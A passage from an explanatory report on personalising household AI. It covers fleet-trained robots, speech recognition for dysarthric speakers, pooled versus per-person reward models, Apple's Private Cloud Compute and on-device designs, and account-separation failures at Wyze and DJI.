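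Households can give the robot their preferences in the same way. Ai and colleagues asked their robot to put rubbish in the tub for dirty dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, the opposite of what it had always done in training. It followed these instructions much more reliably than earlier models did. A family with unusual habits may therefore be able to state them as instructions, without retraining the model.

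### More places or more practice

The 96-robot experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience* could not separate the effect of more robots from that of more data. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of more locations separately from that of more data, using small pavement robots that members of the public steer over the internet as a game. With the same total amount of training data, robots trained in more locations failed less often. More data from the same locations made almost no difference, and seemed to stop helping after about two hours per location.

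Their results fit a power law:

failure rate ∝ (number of locations)^−0.229

Doubling the number of locations therefore cuts failures by about 15%, and halving them takes roughly 21 times as many locations. That favours companies with customers in many different places. *RoboPocket* (2026) cites a similar finding for robot arms, where varied rooms and objects matter more than extra demonstrations in each room.

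Suomela and colleagues also compared pooled, local and combined training on routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. The local models had 25 hours of data from each test location, and the pooled model had 3,600 hours from 153 other places.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 metres | Average distance before first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 1.86 | 39 m |
| Pooled only | 0.86 | 64 m |
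| Both | 0.67 | 123 m |

The local models tended to repeat a memorised route and ignore the destination. For reasons the researchers could not determine, one of them only drove straight ahead, which lowers the local average. The combined model succeeded on only slightly more of the short test segments than the pooled model, but went almost twice as far before its first failure.

Local training also works less well when the home changes, a weakness the thermostat model leaves out. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, trained a general robot model to wipe a whiteboard and to put plates in a rack, using about 50 and 100 demonstrations from a single setting. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model succeeded in 70–80% of attempts in that setting but only 30–50% on average when the objects, background or camera position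 changed.

Their remedy, called RETAIN, resembles the thermostat's blend. It averages every weight of the model before and after fine-tuning:

merged weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

In the changed settings, merged models that had also been trained on some of the original training data succeeded more than 60% of the time with the plates and almost 80% with the whiteboard. They also kept the original model's other skills. Merging helped more when the original model had been trained on more data. The researchers chose α by trying a few values in a separate changed setting, since they have no formula for it and do not fully understand why the method works. A household robot would need a way to choose α that doesn't require its owner to set up such a test.

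### Speech that the shared model rarely heard

A speech recogniser that works well on average can still work badly for some people, such as those with dysarthria, a group of speech disorders in which nerve or muscle damage affects control of speech. Developers measure recognisers by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. According to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), this rate often exceeds 30% for people with moderate dysarthria and 60% for those with severe dysarthria.

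For years, the main remedy was a personal model. Google's Project Euphonia collected recordings from people with many kinds of speech disorder, and researchers fine-tuned a recogniser for each person on their own recordings. This works well, but recording hundreds of phrases can be exhausting, especially for the people who find speaking hardest. A disease such as ALS may also keep changing the speaker's voice until the model no longer fits it.

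Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, tried improving the shared model instead. They took a recogniser with 2 billion parameters and added about 1,000 hours of Euphonia recordings from 1,246 people to roughly 100,000 hours of other speech. The test used different speakers and phrases.

| Severity | Word error rate before | After |
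|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Moderate | 29.5% | 19.6% |
| Severe | 48.1% | 31.3% |

Performance on typical speech stayed the same. The original model had worked poorly for these speakers largely because its training data did not represent them, and one set of weights could handle both kinds of speech. The recogniser can distinguish them from the audio, much as a robot can locate the sink from its camera image. But when the researchers sampled disordered speech far more heavily during training, the model got worse at recognising it, perhaps because it was trained too much on a limited set of phrases.

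The personal models were still more accurate. On a subset of the recordings, the large shared model's error rate fell from 28.8% to 17.5%, while personal versions of a much smaller model reached 11.3%. The shared model had therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap. This comparison may understate the benefit of personalisation, because a personal version of the large model might have done better. On the other hand, Tobin and colleagues kept the test phrases out of the shared model's training but do not say whether they did so for the personal models, which could have given those models an advantage.

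That precaution could matter a lot. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports that errors fell more when the training data included the test sentence than when it included the speaker. Some of the improvement that seems to come from learning a person's voice may therefore come from learning what people say in tests. In the same study, pooled fine-tuning of a public recogniser roughly halved the errors on a panel of 41 speakers, which is further evidence that shared models can still improve.

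Other recent work favours combining training data from different speakers. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) found that training first on speech from many people with dysarthria and then on speech from one of them worked as well as or better than training on that person's speech alone. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training on a mixture of typical and disordered speech worked much better than training on either alone.

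Personal models remain important for people whose speech is hardest to recognise. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) describes a way to reduce how much these speakers have to record. The researchers built a synthetic version of one speaker's voice and used it to generate extra training data. The recogniser got 7.3% of characters wrong, but a result from one person is little evidence of how well the method would work for others. Tobin and colleagues expect the shared model to be good enough for many people with mild speech disorders, and a personal one to work better when speech is severely impaired or accuracy is critical.

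Privacy protections can make shared learning less effective, because the noise added to hide individuals also hides speech patterns that only a few people have. Project Euphonia avoided this problem by recruiting volunteers who agreed to share their recordings.

### When people want different answers

Adding more varied data helps if the input indicates what kind of user made the request, but not when two people make the same request and want different answers. If half of all households like 18°C and the other half like 22°C, the average of 20°C is wrong for everybody, no matter how many homes the company collects data from.

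Assistants trained on human ratings have this problem because the usual reward model gives each answer one score for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this assumes all raters share the same preferences. Suppose everyone values accuracy, but half the raters like short answers and half like long ones. The model learns to reward accuracy and ignore length. If instead 60% prefer short answers, it learns to favour them, and an assistant trained for the highest score may then give short answers to the other 40% as well.

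Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested this with 60 simulated raters, split equally among those who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model agreed with the raters' choices 46.9% of the time. When software sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a separate model for each, agreement rose to 67.9% overall, and from 40.3% to 73.1% for the worst-served group.

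This is weak evidence about real people. The single model did worse than a coin toss, so it was a poor baseline. The researchers did not train an assistant with either version, and they blame the majority's dominance for the unfairness even though their three groups were the same size. A preliminary study with real rating data, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), also found that separate reward models matched each group of raters better. It leaves open whether the improvement justifies the extra computing.

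Completely separate models waste what the groups have in common. A more economical design scores an answer A to a request x as

score for person i = φ(x, A) · θᵢ

Here φ lists features of the answer, such as its accuracy and length, and θᵢ lists how much person i cares about each. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Everyone's data can help the model learn φ, while θᵢ differs between people or groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses this idea for groups with partly shared preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether one model can infer a new person's θ from a few example choices placed in its input.

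A few examples can be enough when people fall into distinct types. If every household is known to prefer either 18°C or 22°C, three adjustments averaging 22°C make the warmer type about 14 times as likely as the cooler one, even with the same noisy dial. Data from the fleet provides the list of types, and the household's own adjustments only have to show which one it belongs to. However, a household that fits none of the types will still be assigned the nearest one.

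### Which knowledge travels

The table ranks six kinds of household knowledge by how well they are likely to transfer. The evidence is good for physical skills and speech. The other rankings are based mainly on the reasoning above, because none of these studies measured how names or routines carry over between homes.

| Knowledge | What other homes can teach | What this home must supply |
|---|---|---|
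| Physical skills | How to grasp, wipe and fold | Practice with unusual objects |
| Language | Words, grammar and most ways of speaking | Examples of speech that the shared model still mishears |
| Layouts | How to recognise a sink or a doorway | The map, and what is behind closed doors |
| Tastes | How the task works and which tastes are common | Which of them this person has |
| Routines | A plausible first guess at bedtime | The actual times and exceptions |
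| Names | How names usually sound | Who Siobhan is and which lamp is "the big light" |

Names transfer worst but are the easiest to learn locally. They differ completely between homes, so T is very large. S is very small because a statement like "this is the big light" contains almost no noise. One such statement is enough, and the device should simply store the name.

Tastes and routines are harder because both variances are large. The film-tagging experiments fit this pattern, since personal adapters helped most for people with long histories. Routines also change. If only the last 30 days reflect how a family lives now, the local error cannot fall below S/30, however long the device has been in the house. After a new baby or a change of job, n starts again from zero, and for a while the average home may again predict the family's routine better than the family's own data.

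## Personal memory in the cloud and split designs

Suppose Ana tells the assistant on her phone that her doctor wants her to take her new pills with food and come back in six weeks. A month later she asks, "Remind me what the doctor said." To answer her, a program only has to find the saved note and a model has to read it. This requires no data from other people and no training on her phone. Companies and researchers divide the finding and reading between the device and the cloud in several ways.

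### A shared model with a memory for each account

A chat assistant usually stores the note on the company's servers. It may save a short fact that a model has extracted from the conversation, the whole conversation, or both. When Ana asks her question, a program on the server retrieves the best matches from her account's records and adds them to the shared model's input.

Ana can therefore ask from any device, and the memory survives if she loses her phone. She also gets a much larger model than a phone can run. Salemi (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, measured the effect of model size on 2,830 questions that people had posted. Each question came with the person's earlier questions as a personal history and a list of points that a good answer for that person would cover. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the list. A 14-billion-parameter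 model scored 0.424 without the history and 0.492 with ten relevant records from it. A 3-billion-parameter model with the same kind of access to the history scored 0.395, which is lower than the larger model scored without it.

The disadvantage is that the company holds Ana's medical note in a form its software can read. Whether the company also trains on the note depends on its policy and her settings. Memories complicate those settings because they carry over between conversations. If Ana mentions the tablets while training is off and turns training on a month later, the software may copy the old note into a new conversation that the company is allowed to train on. The company would have to remove the note before training to respect her earlier choice. Similarly, deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a fact extracted from it, just as deleting Alexa transcripts doesn't necessarily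 delete reminders.

### A small model on the phone and a larger one that forgets

Apple keeps the memory on the phone instead. A small model on the phone handles the requests it can, and harder ones go to larger models in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a set of servers that Apple designed to delete each request after answering it. Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026) argue for this general approach in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* and call it "hybrid by design, local by default".

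Finding the note about the tablets is easy enough for the phone. If Ana wants the doctor's advice compared with a long hospital letter and her calendar, the phone may need help. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens to such a request:

1. The phone puts the question and the relevant personal data into one request. The server remembers nothing about Ana, so everything it needs has to travel with the question.
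2. The phone attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request is valid without identifying her. A relay run by another company hides her internet address.
3. A load balancer, which assigns work to servers, offers the phone a small group of them without knowing who is asking. The phone checks that they are running software listed in a public log, and encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
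4. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The small group in step 3 protects Ana if an attacker takes over a single server. That server could read only a small portion of all requests, and the attacker could not steer Ana's requests to it.

Apple's staff should see only operational measurements and the limited information needed for routing. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so engineers repairing a fault cannot browse users' requests. If a program accidentally writes a request to a server's storage, the request becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the server replaces the encryption key and never saves the old one.

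Outsiders can inspect the software that runs on these servers and compare it with the log, which is far more than most cloud services allow. But Apple gives itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the corresponding software, so phones may trust a version that no outside researcher has examined. Apple also publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers have to examine the rest as compiled programs, which are harder to read. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions the servers.

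Apple's promise to keep nothing also depends on using the system only for inference, as the security company Trail of Bits pointed out in its critique *PCC* (2024). Training would keep some information from the data in the model's weights. Google's keyboard system, which does train in protected hardware, also has to store people's encrypted text in the meantime.

### Apple's requests in Google's data centres

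Until 2026, all PCC requests ran on Apple's chips in data centres that Apple controlled. Apple's June 2026 generation of five models changed that. Two run on the device, two run on servers with Apple's chips, and the most capable runs on NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud. Apple uses this last model for complex reasoning and tasks that involve operating other software. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes the result as a three-tier privacy architecture.

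InfoQ (2026) noted that some of Apple's most privacy-sensitive work now happens on infrastructure that Apple neither owns nor operates. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a safeguard for this arrangement, a tamper-evident record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak user data, proof of what software is running must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, and has promised to publish all of that software.

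The two companies described the system's readiness differently. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two Google engineers, wrote that it "meets the rigorous security, confidentiality, and transparency goals" Apple had set. Apple's own announcement the same week said that the protections would be "gradually ramping" towards the complete set during the summer preview, so people who tried the preview may not have had all of them. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reported in July that iOS 26 and iOS 27 both ask for permission before sending anything.

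Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said at the launch that data is never stored, but that describes only how PCC answers a request. Apple may still keep what Ana said to Siri if she has opted in to sharing it for training.

Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing are comparable services that also run language models in TEEs or similar protected environments. All three are meant to hide requests from the company running the servers. But Daly and colleagues note that the services differ in their exact guarantees and in how much outsiders can inspect. Apple's promises about deletion and published software therefore may not apply to Google's or Meta's services.

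### A server that drafts and a device that corrects

With PCC, Ana's device still has to send her records to a server. Salemi's system, P³, sends the server only her question, and her device edits the answer as the server writes it. P³ is useful for questions that need both general knowledge and personal records, such as "How should I fit my new tablets around meals?" It wouldn't help with "remind me what the doctor said", because the server has none of the information needed for the answer.

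1. Ana's device searches her records and picks out ten that bear on the question.
2. The server, which has seen only the question, drafts the next ten tokens of an answer.
3. A small model on the device, which has the question and the records, checks each token in turn. It accepts the token if

   P(server's token) / P(device's favourite token) ≥ 0.05

   where both probabilities come from the device's model.
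4. If a token fails, the device substitutes its own favourite and throws away the rest of the draft. The server then continues from the corrected text.

Suppose the server has written "Take the tablets before". The device's model, whose input includes the doctor's advice, gives "before" a probability of 1% and "with" 60%. The device overrules the server only when its model rates its own choice more than 20 times as likely as the server's. Here "with" is 60 times as likely, so the device writes "with" and the server continues from there. In the tests, the device's model supplied about 9% of the tokens.

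Salemi tested two families of models. In one, the server's model had 14 billion parameters and the device's had 3 billion. In the other, the server's had 12 billion and the device's had 4 billion.

| Method | Server sees the records | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with records | No | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Large model without records | No | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| P³ | No | 0.462 | 0.587 |
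| Large model with records | Yes | 0.492 | 0.640 |

P³ beat both of the other private methods. Salemi emphasises that it reached 90% to 96% of the score of the large model with full access, depending on the set of questions, but the large model reached about 85% of that score with no records. Personal records improved the large model's score, and P³ achieved 56% of that improvement with Qwen and 43% with Gemma, so Ana would give up about half the benefit of personalisation to keep her records at home.

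### What the server can still guess

Salemi also tested how much the server could learn about a person from the question and the finished answer. In one test, another model picked the user from five similar profiles, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. It was right 22.5% of the time when the large model had answered without any records and 24% with P³. In the second test, it chose a fact about the user, such as occupation or religion, from five options. It was right 55% of the time without the records, 58.5% with P³, and 100% when the server received the records themselves.

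Each test used only 200 examples, so an increase of 1.5 or 3.5 points could easily be chance, but the real increase could also be several points larger. The attacking model also had less information than a real server, which could identify exactly which of its words the device had rejected. For example, replacing "before" with "with" gives a clue about Ana's prescription.

The question itself is the bigger leak. The 55% figure means that people's questions, paired with generic answers, often revealed personal facts even without their records. Salemi first chose the wrong profiles at random, but the question alone then identified the right user almost every time, so the reported test used similar profiles instead. Keeping Ana's history on her phone does little to hide a medical condition if her question names it.

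P³ replaces some private details with a placeholder before text goes back to the server. The version Salemi tested looks for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. It would miss the name of a drug unless Ana had added it to her own list.

Two other ways to protect her records look simpler but have worse problems. The phone could send a scrambled summary of them, but if the summary is good enough to personalise answers, the company can also query it without her involvement, as often as it likes. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but it can make the computation more than a thousand times slower.

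P³ is not ready for phones either. Salemi ran both models on data-centre processors and did not measure battery use. The commercial services for GPT and Gemini do not let a device edit a half-written answer and have the model resume from it, so their owners would have to add this feature. The method also needs frequent contact with the server. At ten tokens per draft, a 300-token answer takes at least 30 exchanges. If each exchange adds 50 milliseconds of network delay, 30 of them add 1.5 seconds. A dropped connection also stops the answer partway.

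### Why robots split the work differently

Ana can wait 1.5 seconds for advice about tablets, but a robot handing her a cup of coffee cannot always wait that long. Physical Intelligence points out that the world keeps moving while the robot's model computes, and that with poor timing the robot might spill the coffee in someone's lap instead of handing it over.

Many robot makers split the model into two layers, according to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026). A planning layer processes the scene and plans what to do a few times a second, and an action layer turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The action layer has to stay on the robot, but the planning layer can run in a data centre because the robot can follow the last plan until the next one arrives.

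The planning layer also needs the most computing power. Leading robot models have about 5 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models, but they process new pictures continuously. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots, has about a tenth of the computing power of the company's B200 data-centre processor. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts video of what will happen next and derives the robot's movements from it, needed two processors even more powerful than the B200 to keep up with the robot.

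A robot cannot practically carry such a processor because it would drain the battery too quickly. A humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, and the processor uses 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, several times what the rest of the robot uses in normal motion. Chiam and colleagues write that it would flatten the battery in minutes, but their figures imply about an hour and a half with the robot standing still, which is too short for a day of housework. A Thor, by comparison, uses 40 to 130 watts.

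Cost is another reason to run large models in the cloud. A maker that puts a computer in every robot pays for all the computers in advance, including those that sit idle. Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots could share one B300, a newer data-centre processor, running DreamZero. Each run of the model supplied 1.6 seconds of movement, so the next instructions had to arrive within that time. With seven robots sharing the processor, 99% of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds. The team had sped up the model without the retraining this normally requires, and did not check how well it still did its tasks. But if the figure holds, one processor might serve more than seven households, since few owners run a robot all day. The maker would still need enough capacity for busy periods, such as after dinner.

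The test assumed a network delay of 10 milliseconds, with the processor close to the robots. A more distant data centre might add 50 milliseconds, which would still be fast enough. Homes are harder because the connection can be interrupted. In the slowest 1% of responses, the robot has less than half a second to spare, and switching between Wi-Fi access points could use that up. Upload speed matters too, because the robot sends pictures and receives only short instructions, while wireless chips have usually favoured downloads. Any robot that depends on a server therefore needs a simple onboard program that can take over safely when the connection fails.

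Companies differ on where to run their models. Figure runs its Helix model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 on a data-centre processor. Chiam and colleagues expect Google DeepMind to favour the cloud for heavy planning, but the company also offers a model for robots that must work without a connection. According to the company's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, that model can adapt to a new kind of robot with fewer than 200 examples.

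### Local running and later collection

Sunday Robotics makes Memo, a two-armed household robot on wheels whose jobs include folding laundry. Chiam and colleagues expect that small companies such as Sunday may start with models that fit on the robot, because their first products will do a narrow range of jobs. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry "solved"* (2026) reported that Memo, using a new model called ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments in homes it had never entered. The model used the same weights in every home, with no extra training.

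ACT-2 is therefore a shared model, whichever computer runs it. Sunday paid more than 2,000 people to do chores in about 500 homes while wearing gloves that recorded their hand movements. It trained the model on these recordings, then refined it with data from its laboratory. The habits of a family that owns a Memo, such as folding towels in thirds, do not change the model's weights.

Sunday plans to put Memo in its first customers' homes in late 2026, and those robots could become another source of training data even if they run the model on board. The delays that make it awkward to control a robot from a data centre do not matter for training, because the robot can save a day's video and upload it overnight, much as an Echo using Local Voice Control uploads its recordings later.

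## Keeping accounts and household members apart

Video from a household robot can reach the wrong person in several ways. A contractor may copy it, the company's servers may send it to another customer, or the owner's husband may open it in an app they share. A protection against one of these may not prevent the others.

### Staff and contractors

In 2020, a picture of a woman sitting on a toilet appeared on Facebook. *Tu robot aspirador sabe algo más que aspirar* (Babiloni, 2026) reports that a development version of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum took the picture, that iRobot passed it with others to the data-labelling company Scale AI, and that workers there leaked it. MIT Technology Review broke the story in 2022. iRobot replied that the vacuum was a development unit and that the people in its test programme had expressly agreed to the recording.

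That defence matters to customers who bought an ordinary Roomba, but agreeing to help test a vacuum is very different from agreeing to appear on Facebook. Better encryption would not have prevented the leak, because labellers have to see a picture to draw boxes around the objects a model is learning to recognise. A company can blur people, discard bathroom pictures and stop labellers from downloading files, but it cannot easily stop someone from photographing a screen.

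The same risk arises wherever people review recordings or steer a robot remotely. Amazon cites customers' ability to delete their recordings and manage their use as one of the safeguards for its human review of Alexa requests. This reduces the number of clips a reviewer might hear, but does not control what the reviewer does with them. Private Cloud Compute and Google's keyboard system go further by making users' data unreadable to staff, but then nobody can listen to a failed request to find out what went wrong.

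### How a server decides whose data to send

Most separation between customers depends on two checks. Suppose Ana opens an app and requests the latest clip from camera 57:

1. The app sends a token, a string of characters that the server issued when Ana logged in. The server uses it to establish that the request comes from her account. This is authentication.
2. The server looks up whether her account owns camera 57, or whether the owner has shared it with her. This is authorisation.
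3. If both checks succeed, the server sends the clip.

An assistant that remembers its users needs the same checks. Ana and Ben use the same weights, so the software keeps them apart by selecting whose notes to add to the model's input, or whose adapter to load. If it selected Ben's notes by mistake, the model might give Ana his doctor's advice. She would probably notice a stranger's kitchen in a camera clip, but she might not notice anything wrong with a fluent sentence about taking tablets with food.

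Authentication can fail independently of authorisation. Check Point Research found an older flaw in DJI's login system that let an attacker take over a customer's account using one identifying cookie, a small piece of data stored by a browser. Even a perfect authorisation check would then give the attacker the customer's data, because the server would identify the attacker as the customer.

### Wyze's mixed-up cameras

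On 16 February 2024, an outage at AWS disconnected home cameras made by the American company Wyze for several hours. As the cameras came back online, some customers found pictures of other people's homes in their list of recent events.

In its *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024), Wyze blamed a third-party caching library that it had recently added. A cache keeps copies of information that a server needs often, so the server doesn't have to look it up each time. This one handled records matching users to devices. When the cameras all reconnected at once, the library became overloaded and matched some data to the wrong accounts. Nobody had stolen a password, and the customers who saw the pictures had logged in normally.

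Wyze first reported 14 cases but eventually counted about 13,000 customers who had received thumbnails from other people's cameras, according to 9to5Mac's *Wyze camera breach let 13,000 customers view other people's homes*. Of these customers, 1,504 tapped on the thumbnails. Most taps only enlarged the picture, but a few opened a video. Wyze (2024) said in a forum post that the mix-up had not affected live streams and that it had affected a little under 0.25% of users, including those whose pictures went to somebody else.

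Wyze removed the library and added another check before customers could open event videos. It also stopped using a cache to check who owned which camera until it could find a replacement and test it under extreme load. Looking up the owner every time is slower, but it also avoids relying on outdated permissions. If Ana withdraws Ben's access to a camera after they separate, an old cached record might let him keep watching until it expires.

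### The Romo's missing rule

The flaw in DJI's Romo vacuum was simpler, and potentially worse, because a person could choose whose home to look into. Software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers, extracted his vacuum's token and connected his own program. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reported that his credentials also gave him access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, including live camera feeds, microphone audio and maps. The vacuums' internet addresses revealed their approximate locations. Azdoufal reported the flaw to The Verge instead of exploiting it (Fortune, 2026).

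DroneXL (2026) traced the problem to a missing access rule. The vacuums used MQTT, a common messaging system for connected devices. Each device publishes messages under a topic, and a central program called a broker passes them to that topic's subscribers. Ana's vacuum might publish its position under "vacuums/ana/position". A subscriber can also use a wildcard, such as "vacuums/#", to request every topic beginning with "vacuums". The broker should have a rule that limits Ana's token to her own topics. DJI's broker had no such rule, so once it had checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer, it let him subscribe to everyone's messages. His program collected more than 100,000 of them in nine minutes.

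DJI said that it had always encrypted the connection. Encryption protects messages from eavesdroppers on the way to the server, but Azdoufal was receiving them from the server as a logged-in customer. DroneXL had earlier praised the Romo for storing its maps on the robot, yet Azdoufal could generate an accurate floor plan of a stranger's home from the messages. Before the flaw came to light, DJI had also advertised two-factor authentication for first-time camera access. This helps against someone who steals a password, but the system still needs a rule about which cameras a genuine customer may see.

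DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* describes a "backend validation issue" that the company found in a routine review in late January and two outside researchers then also reported. DJI deployed fixes on 8 and 10 February 2026 and found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. According to DroneXL's summary of The Verge's reporting, however, Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still visible, including the journalist's own, shortly after a DJI spokesperson said the flaw was fixed. The first fix had not reached all of DJI's servers. On 17 February, at least one other serious flaw remained unfixed, and The Verge withheld its details while DJI worked on it.

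The Romo had passed independent security assessments in 2025, including certification to ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices. However, a device's certificate is limited evidence about the company's servers. So is the 2026 penetration test that DJI cites for its next model. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* reports that the test covered the robot and the DJI Home app and produced no findings of medium risk or higher, but the rule that was missing in February belonged to neither.

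### What Local Data Mode turns off

DJI later responded with Local Data Mode, which keeps data on the robot and processes it there instead of on DJI's servers. The company had developed the mode years earlier for drones, to reassure government and business customers with sensitive data, and introduced it on the Romo 2, its second vacuum, in October 2026. *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that navigation, obstacle avoidance and the other core cleaning features still work in this mode. The mode is exclusive to the Romo 2, so it does not help owners of the model that had the flaw.

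*DJI Romo 2* (Keller, 2026) describes a mode, presented by DJI in September, in which the phone controls the robot over Bluetooth, without Wi-Fi or the internet. The owner still needs a connection to create an account and let the robot map the home for the first time. DJI promises only that uploads stop once the owner turns the mode on, so it may receive data from the house before then.

Keller's statement that all functions remain available can only be true for somebody at home, because Bluetooth has a short range. An owner at work cannot use it to start the vacuum or check on a pet through the camera. The owner would probably also lose updates. When DJI developed the drone version, it explained that its apps normally use the internet to fetch maps and new software, and that the mode stops this traffic. A vacuum would presumably have to reconnect for security fixes too.

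Reports also differ on what the mode disconnects. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (2026) described it as disconnecting the DJI Home app, while the summary in TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum* (2026) described it as disconnecting the robot. The difference matters if the robot remains on the home Wi-Fi, because the owner is then relying on its software not to upload anything. An owner could test whether the robot needs the Wi-Fi by switching off the router.

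Keeping data in the home removes the shared broker through which one customer could reach thousands of others, so an attacker would have to break into each robot separately. Researchers broke into an Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum in 2024 and looked through its camera, but spying on 7,000 homes this way would take much longer than going through a shared broker.

### Recognising who is speaking

Inside the home, a login usually tells a speaker which household it belongs to, but not which member is talking. To find out, it can compare voices. During setup, Ana says a few phrases and the software turns them into a voice profile, a list of numbers that captures features of her voice. It converts each later request into a similar list, v, and compares it with her profile, p. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

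similarity = (v · p) / (length of v × length of p)

The dot again means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The closer the score is to 1, the more alike the voices. If Ana's profile scores higher than anyone else's and exceeds a set threshold, the software treats the request as hers. Otherwise it treats the speaker as a guest.

The table uses invented scores to show why no threshold is perfect.

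| Person speaking | Similarity to Ana's profile | Threshold of 0.60 | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.82 | Accepted as Ana | Accepted as Ana |
| Ana with a cold | 0.66 | Accepted as Ana | Treated as a guest |
| Ana's sister | 0.68 | Accepted as Ana | Treated as a guest |
| Ben | 0.35 | Not accepted as Ana | Not accepted as Ana |

With the lower threshold, Ana's sister could ask what the doctor said and hear the answer, which is a false acceptance. With the higher one, Ana loses access to her own notes whenever she has a cold, which is a false rejection. Her sister's score is higher than Ana's when Ana has a cold, so any threshold that lets Ana in with a cold also lets her sister in.

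If the speaker mistakes Ben for Ana, he gets her information instead of his own. The mistake can also have effects after the conversation ends. If Ben says he has stopped eating meat and the assistant saves this under Ana's name, it may suggest vegetarian recipes to her for months.

Even small error rates can cause regular mistakes in a busy kitchen. If family members make 30 requests a day and visitors make 10, a speaker with a hypothetical false rejection rate of 5% and false acceptance rate of 2% would, on average, fail to recognise a family member 1.5 times a day and mistake a visitor for one every five days. To get useful rates for a real product, testers would need to use short commands in noisy rooms, and include children whose voices are changing and relatives who sound alike. A test on unrelated adults reading long sentences would make the product look more reliable than it is at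 home.

The harm also depends on what a match unlocks. Playing Ana's music for her sister is a minor mistake, so a low threshold makes sense. For medical notes, messages or the front door, the device should also require a second check, such as confirmation on Ana's phone, because a relative has many chances to try and may be able to play a recording of Ana's voice.

Even perfect recognition would not make a spoken answer private. If Ana asks about her medication while Ben is in the room, he can hear the answer even if the smart speaker identifies her correctly. Sending the answer to her phone would avoid this.

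### Whose history is it?

Voice recognition determines what an assistant retrieves, but access to stored Alexa history depends on the Amazon account. The person who manages the account can review its Alexa recordings, transcripts and typed requests in the app, on a web page or on an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen. If the kitchen speaker is registered to Ana's account, her history can include what Ben or their daughter asked it. Giving each of them a voice ID would help Alexa personalise its answers, but would not by itself stop Ana from reviewing their requests.

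Google's speakers have long let several people link their own Google accounts through Voice Match. This keeps each person's information separate, though the system can still mistake one voice for another and open the wrong account. It is harder to establish how finely Alexa+ and Google's newer Gemini assistant separate what they remember by family member. "We're going to Portugal in June" might belong to the person who said it or to everyone in the house, and the household might not want guests to hear it. A sensible design would record who supplied each fact and who may hear it, and ask when this is unclear.

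Alexa's recording settings create a conflict between privacy from Amazon and privacy within the family. Alexa uses voice IDs to tell family members apart, but choosing not to save recordings deletes the household's voice IDs. Automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months may also stop voice ID from working, because it can delete the recordings that Alexa used to learn the voice.

Children and guests have even less control. An adult usually creates the account and chooses the settings, and a guest may not know that the speaker is there. Echo speakers have a light that shows when the device is sending audio and a button that disconnects power from the microphones, and neither requires an account. But a visitor has to know what the light means and feel able to press the button in someone else's home.

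### When the threat lives in the house

In 2023, a Taiwanese man who suspected his wife of an affair used their robot vacuum to film her. Babiloni reports that he used the recordings in court and won a claim for the violation of his marital rights, but also received a five-month prison sentence for invading her privacy. Checking whether he was allowed to use the vacuum would not have stopped him, because it was his own.

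Keeping the recordings on the robot would not have protected her either. The company and strangers would have had no copy, but the man in the house would still have had one. Local storage may even help someone in his position, because he can keep or copy evidence without leaving a trace on a company's servers. Local storage can also make personal memories easy to read. For instance, anyone who can unlock the phone may be able to read the HUOZIIME keyboard's plain-text memory.

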